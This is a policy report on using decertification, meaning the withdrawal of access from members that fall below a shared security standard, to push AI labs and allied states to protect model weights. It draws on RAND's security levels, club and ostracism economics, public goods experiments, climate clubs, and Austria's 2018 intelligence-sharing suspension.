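# Decertification as a way to enforce AI security standards among labs and allied states

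## What decertification is and what it would protect

Decertification means withdrawing a group member's access because it no longer meets the group's security standard. On 22 July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, named ten services whose providers had broken its rules by not answering its emails. It gave the providers until 4 August to send a plan to fix this, and any that did not would lose its certification the next day.

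FedRAMP is an access club, a group of firms or states that gives its members something valuable and can exclude them from it. Its certification is a form of accreditation, a formal finding that a member, site or system meets the club's security standard. The corrective action plan it demanded is a dated commitment to repair a failing, which a club accepts instead of expelling the member immediately. Some researchers think the same approach could work for AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, outlines several options, including an industry body that would certify AI labs and decertify those that fall short. Above all, such a body would protect model weights.

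### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from any given input. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

RAND (2024), the starting point for most later work on the subject, focused on weights because they contain the result of everything expensive about a model: the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs, and RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

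One successful theft is enough because the owner cannot intervene afterwards. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests, repair faults and cut off a customer. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall open-weight models once their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Stolen weights would pose similar risks, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale, and that a rival state could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage.

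There is little public evidence of such thefts. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly; its notes point to models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

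Protecting weights also has limits as a goal. Stolen models become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year, so a thief who takes an old model may gain little beyond what was already free to download. Even a lab that guards its weights perfectly could lose ground through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies say that six China-based AI firms have used this method on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

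### Why one member's weakness harms the rest

The simplest case is a group whose members hold the same secret. If five sites each store a copy of the same weights, a thief needs to break into only one of them, however much the other four spend on security.

AI labs mostly hold different but comparable secrets, so one lab's weak security harms the others less directly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five labs have models of similar capability. Four of them each run a 1 per cent risk of theft in a given year, and the fifth runs a 20 per cent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one frontier model is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.80), or about 23 per cent. If the four careful labs halve their risk, the chance drops to just under 22 per cent. If the careless lab instead cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. Assuming independence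 is optimistic, because an attacker who meets resistance at one lab can turn to the next.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls lab security a "collective-action problem" in which one developer's precautions lose much of their social value unless the rest of the field adopts them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* still included a version of that warning in 2026. Mitch and colleagues found the same pattern in older industries. One utility that neglects security can endanger a whole electricity grid, and fraud pushed the payment card industry to adopt common standards. They add that a lab has a reason to spend less on security if it believes its rivals are doing so.

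All this depends on the labs' secrets being similarly valuable. A lab whose best model is two years behind is a poor target for theft, so a club gains little by policing its security.

### RAND's five security levels

A club that wants to set a standard needs a way to specify how much security is enough. RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5, defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

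| Level | Attacker | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Keeping weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Letting authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
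| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storing weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

The SL4 control takes advantage of the size of frontier models, whose weights, RAND notes, run to terabytes. Through a connection capped at one megabyte per second (a figure chosen only for illustration), one terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave the building, long enough for someone to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users.

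RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. Most experts would therefore support a club that expelled a member for missing SL2, but they could disagree in good faith about an expulsion over SL4.

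RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of what the level would require, intended to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that labs must start early, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

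### The four parts of a regime

A club needs a standard, a way to check compliance, a benefit worth having, and a body with the power to withdraw that benefit before it can decertify anyone. Mitch and colleagues drew a similar list from US regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care: security requirements, compliance verification, enforcement mechanisms, and the leadership and capacity to run the regime. They found that compliance suffered where one of these was weak. They could not establish which regimes produced the best security, because too little of the relevant data is public.

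The standard has to be specific enough to show when a member has failed to meet it. US rules for contractors who handle classified information prescribe detailed procedures, while the rules for chemical plants set 18 security objectives and let each plant choose how to meet them. Detailed rules can encourage box-ticking, as one security expert told Mitch and colleagues, but they make it much easier to show that somebody broke them. RAND's levels are not yet specific enough to serve as this kind of standard, and RAND says that its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

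The cheapest check is self-attestation, a member's own statement that it meets the standard. The US Department of Defense once relied on this for its contractors. In 2019, auditors found that firms in a sample had not consistently put the required controls in place (some lacked multifactor authentication, an SL1 measure on RAND's scale), and the department has since moved many contractors to independent assessment. The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. Under its rules for secure facilities, the chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits the site, so a lab would in effect be approving its own buildings.

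The benefit of membership must be worth more than the trouble of complying, and its value depends on the best alternative the member could get outside the club. FedRAMP's benefit is access to the federal market. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of new rules, requires federal agencies to work from the existing certification package when deciding whether to use a certified service, which should spare the provider from proving its case again to each agency. In AI, the benefit might be access to a model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms access to a frontier model so that they could find flaws in their own software, while its terms barred Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that access roughly doubled the number of latent flaws these firms removed, relative to the excluded firms, so losing it would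 mean losing a large benefit. However, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, and the threat of expulsion weakens as that hedge improves.

Finally, security standards need a body with the legal power to enforce them. The North American electricity industry ran voluntary reliability standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not give the industry's standards body the power to penalise offenders until 2005. The US rules for chemical plants set 18 objectives, but the agency in charge has been unable to enforce them since their legal authority expired in 2023.

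### How decertification differs from other penalties

Regulators have other tools besides decertification. A fine leaves a firm's access in place, so a rich firm can treat it as a cost of doing business. Criminal charges suit deliberate wrongdoing. A person who intentionally mishandles US classified information can go to prison, but an under-resourced security team has usually committed no crime. Public shaming works only if customers or investors care. Regulators often combine these tools, as FedRAMP did when it both shamed and threatened ten providers in its notice.

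Like the other three, decertification punishes a member, but it also stops the club from giving further secrets to one that cannot keep them. This limits the damage the member can do from then on, even if the punishment does not deter it. Decertification cannot retrieve anything already shared, and weights that the member has received or trained itself are no safer than before.

Decertification is also narrower than revocation, which is the withdrawal of existing access for any reason. A government that cuts off an ally's intelligence to win a concession over fishing rights has revoked access but not decertified the ally, because the ally could not regain access by improving its security. Motives are often mixed, and a club may cite security when it is angry about something else. A withdrawal is more likely to be decertification if the standard existed before the quarrel began and if repairing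 the security failing would restore access. Revocation as political pressure can still show how fast a club can act and what losses result, but it is poor evidence of whether members tighten their security under threat. The exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms from Project Glasswing was not a decertification either, because they had never had access and the terms barred them by nationality.

### A club of labs and a club of states

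Two quite different clubs could try this in AI, and they have different things to withhold.

A club of labs could withhold several things from an expelled member: warnings about current attacks, access to other members' models for defensive work, or a certificate that customers and governments ask to see. With a government as partner, the club could also offer classified threat intelligence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack. But an expelled lab keeps its weights and goes on training new ones, and cutting it off from threat warnings would make those weights easier to steal, which is what the club exists to prevent. Withdrawing a certificate looks like a better penalty because the lab would lose customers without its defences being weakened, but this works only if buyers insist on certification.

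A club of allied states would have more benefits to offer its members, and could withdraw them if a member's security failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership that would train a frontier model on a jointly acquired computing cluster, secure enough to resist espionage by states. Participating countries would receive advanced chips and use of the model. The proposal leaves open how they would access the model, which would greatly affect what decertification could achieve. If users in every country connect to a centrally controlled service, the partnership could cut off a country's access within hours. If a licensed organisation in each country receives the weights, the partnership could withhold future models and chips, but a member decertified for poor security would still have the current model's weights.

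### Five questions for every case

Clubs in intelligence sharing, data protection, cloud computing and export control have years of experience withdrawing access or threatening to. Their records are of quite different kinds, but asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What standard did the member breach? If there was none, or if the club wrote it afterwards, the case is one of revocation for some other reason.
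2. Who decided? An independent court or regulator can act against a member that the club's leaders would rather keep, and a club that judges its own members may be tempted to look away.
3. How quickly did access end? A thief may need only days to copy a set of weights, so a procedure that takes years protects very little in the meantime.
4. Did the member change its conduct? This is the test of decertification as a means of enforcement. A member may also leave for its outside option, or promise a repair and never make it.
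5. What did the withdrawal cost the club? The remaining members lose whatever the expelled one contributed, and if that loss is large, every other member can work out that the club will hesitate to do it again.

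## Theory and experiments on expelling members

Economists have had a theory of clubs since James Buchanan published *An Economic Theory of Clubs* in 1965. Before then, they dealt mainly with purely private goods, which one person or family consumes, and purely public goods such as national defence, which benefit everybody whether or not they pay. Buchanan wrote about the goods in between, such as swimming pools and shared hotel bathrooms, which a group can share among its members while keeping everyone else out.

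Buchanan's main result was that a club has to choose the size of its facility and its number of members together. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to his ideas, explains this with the example of a swimming pool. A larger pool costs more, but every extra member reduces what each of the others pays, so the best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other.

The risk of theft limits the size of a club that shares secrets, much as crowding limits the size of a swimming club. Each new member brings something useful but also gives thieves another target. If each member has an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, a club of five has a 4.9 per cent chance of losing its secret that year, and a club of twenty has an 18 per cent chance. This is a reason to admit few members, or only careful ones, but it does not explain how to keep them careful once they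 have joined.

### Why a group would expel somebody useful

Expelling a member usually hurts the group too, so a member may doubt that the group would do it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, introduce the problem with an invented tribe. The more people hunt, the more meat they bring in per person, but hunters share their meat with everyone, so everyone fishes instead. The elders decide to expel anyone who avoids the hunt. One man avoids it anyway, and argues that the tribe will eat better tomorrow if it lets him join in than if it expels him. The tribe expels him even though he is right about the meat.

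The paper then shows why rational people might do this. A group plays a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a member can cooperate, which has a cost but raises everyone's output, or defect, which avoids the cost but still earns a share of the output. Between rounds, members can vote to expel each other, and a single vote excludes a member for one round. Being expelled is worse than being in a group where nobody cooperates, and the loss from exclusion is larger than the cost of cooperating.

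Without expulsion, nobody has a reason to cooperate in any round. Nobody cooperates in the last round, because no punishment can follow. Everyone knows this, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat of expulsion prevents this. Since everyone will defect in the last round anyway, the group loses nothing by having one fewer member then, so it can credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the round before. Expelling someone in an earlier round does hurt the group, but members still have a reason to vote for it, because anyone who fails to vote against a defector faces expulsion too. The whole group shares the loss of a useful colleague, while the lenient member alone would be punished for leniency.

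This proof assumes that voting puts no direct burden on the voters. Even a small burden would undo it, although Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that a slight taste for punishing wrongdoers would restore it. If voters instead benefited directly, they would expel people who had done nothing wrong. The model therefore does not suit rival sellers, who generally gain when a competitor disappears. Such sellers can rarely expel one another, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note an exception for markets in which the sellers control an agency that has to certify them. AI labs compete for the same customers, so a certification body run by the labs could end up expelling members too readily.

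A credible threat of expulsion can also enforce a bad rule. In one of the paper's examples, six players would each earn 200 over two rounds if they behaved sensibly. Fear of expulsion can make them follow a wasteful custom in the first round, so that each earns only 125. No player breaks the custom alone, because one who did would gain 40 and then lose 150. A security club could enforce a useless checklist in the same way.

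### When a member will comply

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's game, everyone can see who defected, and the group always carries out its threat. Real clubs miss some lapses and forgive others. The simple model below, developed for this report, allows for both.

Suppose access is worth *b* a year more to a member than its outside option, and meeting the security standard costs *c* a year. If the member lets its security lapse, the club detects the lapse each year with probability *q*. If the club detects it, it expels the member permanently with probability *r*. The member values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ is less than one.

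A member that always complies receives *b* − *c* every year. The value of that stream today is:

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

A member that lapses saves the cost and receives *b* this year. It is still in the club next year with probability 1 − *qr*. If *V* is the value today of continuing like this, then:

*V* = *b* + δ(1 − *qr*)*V*, which gives *V* = *b* / (1 − δ + δ*qr*)

The member complies if the first value is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives the condition:

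***c*/*b* ≤ δ*qr* / (1 − δ + δ*qr*)**

The left side is the cost of security as a share of the value of access. The right side is the largest share that the threat of expulsion can induce the member to pay. The table uses δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, so the club detects a lapse in half of the years in which one exists.

| Chance that the club expels a member it has caught (*r*) | Largest share of the value of access the member will spend on complying | How much access must be worth, relative to the cost |
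|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 0.2 | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 0.02 | 8% | 12 times |

A club that expels every offender it catches needs to offer access worth only slightly more than the cost of compliance. A club that expels one in fifty of those it catches has to offer twelve times as much. Even if it caught every lapse within the year, access would still have to be worth 6.6 times the cost of compliance.

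Slow procedures also weaken the threat. If expulsion comes *D* years late and the member keeps neglecting its security in the meantime, the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by δ to the power *D*. A club that always expels offenders, but five years late, must offer about 2.1 times the cost of compliance, which is roughly what it would need if it acted promptly but expelled only one offender in five.

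The cost *c* should be net of whatever good security is worth to the member. A lab already has its own reasons to protect its weights, so the club only has to motivate the additional protection that benefits everyone else. The model also assumes that members lapse by choice, so it is of little use for a member that wants to comply but is bad at it. Technical help may do more in that case than any threat.

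### When the club will carry out its threat

The club's leaders decide whether to expel, so *r* depends on what expulsion would do for them. Let *H* be the future harm that the club avoids by expelling the member, *E* the value of the example it sets for the others, and *L* the contribution it loses. The club expels only if:

***H* + *E* > *L***

Members can also estimate these quantities. If *L* is clearly the largest, they will treat *r* as zero whatever the rules say, and the threat then cannot get them to spend anything.

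The harm an expulsion avoids depends on how members' efforts combine. In a common fund, contributions add up, so the group loses only a stingy member's share. The security of a shared secret is closer to what economists call a weakest-link good, in which the lowest contribution sets the level for everyone. Careful members then have a reason to lower their own standards towards the worst in the group. A minimum standard that everyone trusts can prevent this, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that expulsion can support cooperation in coordination problems of this kind as well as in the prisoners' dilemma.

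In the earlier example of five members, one of them careless, the chance of a theft in a year was about 23 per cent. If all five hold copies of the same weights, removing the careless member's copy cuts it to 4 per cent, so *H* is large. If the club expels that member without removing its copy, the chance does not change and *H* is zero for those weights. Expulsion is therefore worth much more to a club that keeps the weights on a central service or is about to hand over something new.

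How much an expulsion deters the remaining members depends on how similar they are to the one expelled. In a group of thirty similar firms, the others can all learn something from the expulsion of one. But when the members are a handful of allies, each with a special relationship to the leading state, a government may reasonably conclude that its case is different.

The main difficulty with an indispensable member is the loss *L*, which would be ruinous if the member supplies most of what the club has to share. Such a member also gets relatively little from the club that it did not supply itself, so its *b* is small. Both conditions therefore tend to fail for the same member, because the club is reluctant to expel it and it would not suffer much if expelled. Stricter rules do not change this, but the club could lower *L* by developing a second source for whatever the member provides, or it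 could hand the decision to a court or regulator that does not bear the loss.

### Graduated sanctions

Another answer is to use penalties that the club can bear to impose. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for features common to communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, over long periods. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, one such feature is that people who break the rules are likely to receive sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The monitors are the users themselves, or answer to them at least in part, and disputes go quickly to a cheap local forum.

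A mild penalty does the club little harm, so members can believe the club will impose it. In the model above, with δ still at 0.9, a one-year suspension that always follows detection deters as well as a 10 per cent chance of permanent expulsion. For suspension to deter, access has to be worth at least 3.2 times the cost of compliance. That is a higher threshold than the 1.2 times required with certain expulsion, but much lower than the 12 times required if the club is willing to expel only one detected offender in fifty. Suspension also lets the club keep most of an indispensable partner's contribution.

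Forgiveness may also improve detection. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies communities in which a member who is cheated is supposed to tell the neighbours, who then shun the cheater. If shunning is permanent, the victim may do better by keeping quiet and cheating in return, so the community can sustain no more cooperation than each pair could alone. Forgiveness makes more cooperation possible. Similarly, an engineer on one security team might hesitate to report a partner's breach if the report would permanently end a valuable relationship.

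Graduated penalties have a weakness, however, if the first detected lapse brings only a warning. A purely calculating member would neglect its security until it was warned and comply from then on. With *q* at 0.5, the warning would take two years on average to arrive. A fishery can probably recover from two years of slight overfishing, but a thief needs only one successful attempt to copy a set of weights. A corrective action plan would deter better if the member immediately lost something, such as access to the most sensitive material, until it had finished the repairs.

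### Expulsion in the laboratory

Economists have tested expulsion with public goods games, in which each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, recruited 128 students at Brown University and put them in groups of 16. Each player received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 periods, and every dollar put into a shared fund paid 20 cents to each of the 16. In the expulsion version, players saw what everyone had given and could then vote to remove people. Anyone whom at least half of the group voted to remove spent the rest of the game in a second group, whose members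 received only five dollars a period. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a small fee.

When players could not expel anyone, they gave 67 per cent of their money in the first period, 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion allowed, they gave 83 per cent in the first period and about 98 per cent by the twelfth. Average earnings rose, even counting the expelled players, who did badly.

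Expulsions were fairly rare. Groups that had just played without the threat of expulsion removed 4.5 of their 16 members on average, while groups playing with it for a second time removed only 1.25. Much of the threat's effect came from votes that fell short of expulsion. A player who received some votes but stayed in the group usually gave more in the next period, and more still if the group had just expelled somebody else. This is good evidence that warnings work if the people who receive them have seen the group expel someone.

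The voters acted against their own financial interest, since they paid a fee and lost the expelled player's future contributions. A typical expelled player had been giving about six dollars a period, which was worth $1.20 to each of the others. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would never vote to expel. The players did so anyway, presumably because free riders annoyed them. A ministry weighing the loss of an ally's intelligence may be less likely to act on annoyance.

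A group of 16 can easily spare a member or two. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) made expulsion more expensive by using groups of six, so that expelling a player from a full group reduced the most it could earn by a sixth. Their 96 participants, students in Bonn, played ten periods with expulsion and ten without. Removing a player from a full group took three votes, and the expelled player sat out the remaining periods with an allowance of 10 tokens per period.

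The groups still expelled 33 of their 96 members, nearly half of those in the first two periods. Those who remained gave more than 80 per cent of their tokens. Even if expelled members are counted as giving nothing, the average was around 70 per cent, whereas contributions in the ordinary game fell sharply. The gain in earnings after allowing for the smaller groups was less certain, and was significant only at the 7 per cent level in a comparison of whole groups.

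Cooperation in both experiments depended on the threat remaining in force. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, contributions fell steeply in the last period, after which nobody could vote. The researchers suspect that relying on the threat had kept players from learning to trust each other. Lowen and Schmitt (2013), in *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed only one vote on expulsion, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version they added a vote on punishment after the tenth round, and players contributed more in the rounds leading up to it. A security club would probably do better with regular reviews than with one demanding inspection at entry.

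Members expelled in the two main experiments could not return. Those in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' second group soon stopped contributing, because there were too few of them to profit from the fund. By contrast, *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* found that people who had been excluded for selfishness cooperated more afterwards. A club that wants an expelled member to repair its security should therefore offer it a way to rejoin.

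Conditions in these games favor expulsion more than conditions in real security would. Players saw exactly what everyone had given, whereas a lab can hide a breach or fail to notice it. Contributions were added together, so one free rider could not ruin the whole group in a single period. All the players began with equal resources, and none was indispensable.

### Climate clubs

Governments differ in size and can retaliate, and climate economists have modelled both. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that did not penalize countries that stayed out. Each country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world benefits, so each would rather leave the cutting to others. He proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

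He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using every combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no region joined the club. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a 2 per cent tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and the club achieved little except at the highest tariff rates.

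If the other rich countries were already members and the carbon price were $25, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without tariffs, compared with staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining.

The failure at $100 occurs because a higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. In the compliance condition, *c* rises and *b* stays the same. A security club could have the same problem as it moves up RAND's scale. Access valuable enough to make members meet SL2 may be far too little to make them meet SL4, so the club would have to offer more as it raised its standard.

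In Nordhaus's model, a modest tariff makes the countries that impose it richer, so they have an incentive to carry out the threat. Most security clubs lack a penalty with this advantage. Nordhaus contrasts tariffs with sanctions that also hurt the sender, such as European measures against Russian energy companies that raise energy prices in Europe. Ending intelligence sharing with an ally is more like the energy sanctions, since the club loses the intelligence the ally used to send and collects no revenue.

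Nordhaus also assumes that governments would change trade law to forbid retaliation. Böhringer and Rutherford drop that assumption in *Paris after Trump*. They find that other countries cannot credibly threaten carbon tariffs to push the United States back into the Paris Agreement if it can respond with tariffs of its own. A full tariff war with China and Europe might leave the United States worse off than complying, but they conclude that China should prefer American defection to such a war. This is another form of the indispensable-member problem, in which the punishment would hurt its target but the countries that would have to impose it are better off tolerating the offence.

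Hagen and Schneider (2021) find that when outsiders retaliate, trade sanctions help only if the club is already large when it introduces them, and can damage cooperation if the club is small. The sanctions work only if both Europe and the United States are members, so neither could easily be a target. For AI, this suggests recruiting the major suppliers of chips and models before threatening anyone.

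Later models are more favourable to the basic idea, though their results vary with the design. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a climate club could deliver 33 to 68 per cent of the ideal cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. Carbon taxes at the border, which are not meant to make anyone join, would deliver 3.4 per cent. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best club would have a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders and a carbon tax of $110 a tonne, compared with $130 without free riding. It would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, because including them would require a lower tax for everyone. A security club has the same choice between a strict standard with fewer members and a laxer one with more. It has more reason than a climate club to choose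 the strict standard, because its least secure member can lose a secret for everybody.

### Chokepoints and exit

Some states can cut others off without any club vote. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it by collecting information that passes through (the panopticon effect) or by denying others access (the chokepoint effect). When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened to penalize foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. Firms took the threat seriously largely because the country is so important to the global financial network.

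Excluding a country takes laws and institutions as well as size. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, with the internet. The United States and its allies have the laws and agencies to make the messaging hub exclude a country, as long as they agree. On the internet, the US government can make companies hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions for ordering them to shut another country out. Likewise, if a club's AI model ran in one member's data centres, that member would hold a chokepoint, but it would still need a law allowing someone to cut off access.

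Critics object that a chokepoint becomes less effective the more it is used. Each time a hub state cuts somebody off, every other user learns that it could be next and has more reason to build or buy an alternative. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system", which presumably lasts only while the others cannot leave that system. Farrell and Newman themselves say that potential overuse and the responses of targeted states need more study.

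The seriousness of the objection depends on how quickly a substitute becomes good enough. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expect networks to have several possible hubs and their imbalances to shrink over time as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman instead expect the imbalances to last, because complex networks tend to concentrate connections in a few places. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's reasoning about group size also suggests that the existing club has an advantage, since a new club starts with few members and so has less to offer each of them.

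In the compliance model, a better alternative reduces *b*, the value of access above the outside option. For example, if a club expels one in five of the offenders it catches, members comply only when access is worth at least 2.1 times the cost of compliance. A member for which access is worth 2.5 times the cost complies. If an alternative, such as a good open-weight model, reduces that value by a fifth, the ratio drops to 2.0 and the member stops complying. Other members in a similar position would stop at about the same time, so the club might see no change in members' conduct for years while the alternatives improved, and then lose its influence over several of them at once.

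The reason for expulsion also matters, because good security protects a member from decertification but not from losing access for political reasons. Suppose every member of the same club, however careful, has a 10 per cent chance each year of being permanently excluded for reasons unrelated to security. Members then discount the future more heavily, because they may not be in the club to enjoy it, and access has to be worth 3.3 times the cost of compliance instead of 2.1. A state that uses access as general leverage will find it harder to get its partners to spend money on security.

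## Intelligence sharing: case histories of suspended partners

Intelligence services cut off partners for either poor security or political reasons, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applied. Austria's case comes closest to decertification. It is also unusually well documented, because a parliamentary inquiry questioned the officers involved.

### How governments share secrets

Governments that exchange classified information usually first sign a security-of-information agreement. In a typical one, each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, use them only for the agreed purpose, report any loss, and let the other side's security experts visit. These agreements don't require either side to share anything, so a government that loses confidence in a partner can cut what it sends to almost nothing the next day, without proving a breach or ending the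 agreement. Ending the agreement is a more public step, which South Korea threatened to take against Japan during a trade dispute in 2019.

Before sharing intelligence, a government wants to know whether the partner's people, buildings and computers are secure. A personnel clearance permits someone who has passed a background check to see secrets up to a given level. Site accreditation covers matters such as locks, alarms and storage, and computer accreditation sets the highest level of secret a system may hold. In Austria, according to Vindobona's *Austria's Intelligence Services*, the military's counterintelligence office accredits military systems. The receiving country usually does most of this work, so unless the supplier sends inspectors, it is relying on something close to self-attestation.

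The most important restriction on intelligence after it has been shared is originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a secret decides who else may see it. If Denmark sends Austria a report, Austria needs Danish permission to pass it to Italy. No technical barrier enforces this, so Denmark has to trust Austria to keep its promise. A country that gave model weights to an ally under the same rule would have to trust that ally in the same way.

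### Clearances for companies

The United States applies similar rules to private contractors. A company needs a facility clearance, which is a finding that it may have access to classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out how a company gets and loses one. A company cannot apply for itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and it must need the access for particular work. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold personal clearances, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. To store classified information on its own premises, it needs a separate approval of its safeguards.

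The responsible security agency can withdraw a clearance in three ways:

- **Invalidation.** The company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts. It can continue with existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees.
- **Administrative termination.** The company no longer needs access, so the clearance ends without any suggestion of fault.
- **Revocation.** The company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or cannot comply with the security rules. This is decertification.

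After termination or revocation, the company must return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

Invalidation is a good example of a graduated sanction. The company immediately loses something it wants, while the government does not have to abandon a half-built weapon or satellite. But a company that continues its existing contracts also keeps the secrets that go with them, so invalidation limits future exposure much more than present exposure. The duty to return material goes further, and a club that distributes model weights would want an equivalent. It could order an expelled member to delete its copy, but would struggle to confirm that no other copy existed.

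### Austria after the 2018 raid

The BVT was Austria's domestic intelligence service from 2002 until 2021. It belonged to the Club de Berne, an informal group in which European domestic services have exchanged information since 1971. On 28 February 2018, police working for anti-corruption prosecutors raided its headquarters. Herbert Kickl, the interior minister at the time, belonged to the far-right Freedom Party, which had signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's ruling party.

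Two opposition parties, JETZT and NEOS, wrote reports for the parliamentary inquiry that quote the testimony at length. Their commentary is partisan, and both parties wanted to show that Kickl had done serious damage. The testimony itself is a better source than most accounts of intelligence disputes, which rely on anonymous officials.

A duty judge approved the raid by telephone late the night before, after a call of 10 to 15 minutes. A police unit that specialised in street crime carried it out, and its officers got in by pretending they had come for a meeting. According to JETZT, they seized a hard drive that should have been in a safe. It held a backup of Neptun, a highly secret system for communicating with partner services, and information about undercover agents. An appeal court later ruled five of the six searches in the case unlawful.

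From the partners' point of view, the police had taken their secrets without asking them. In June, the head of the prosecutors' office said that the office held no classified foreign documents as far as it knew, but it had only just started going through the data. By then the BVT was warning her that the Club might suspend it. The BVT wanted a damage analysis to show its partners.

#### What the partners restricted

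The restrictions began without announcement. The head of the BVT's extremism unit testified that in May 2018 one of her staff learned, two hours before leaving for the airport, that he could not go to a meeting abroad. She did not know why. In September she discovered that other meetings had taken place without her unit, and counterparts told her they had not been allowed to contact it. The Danish service withdrew an invitation. A Finnish message marked "Except BVT Vienna" reached the BVT by mistake.

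The Club also shut the BVT out of its working groups after the raid. Peter Gridling, the BVT's director, testified that it resumed full participation in October 2018, about seven months later. Its participation ended again after an Austrian newspaper published the Finnish document in November. JETZT reports that the BVT came under pressure to leave the groups "voluntarily" after the publication. It was still outside them when the inquiry finished its hearings in 2019. The Social Democrats' report, also published by the Austrian Parliament, confirms this.

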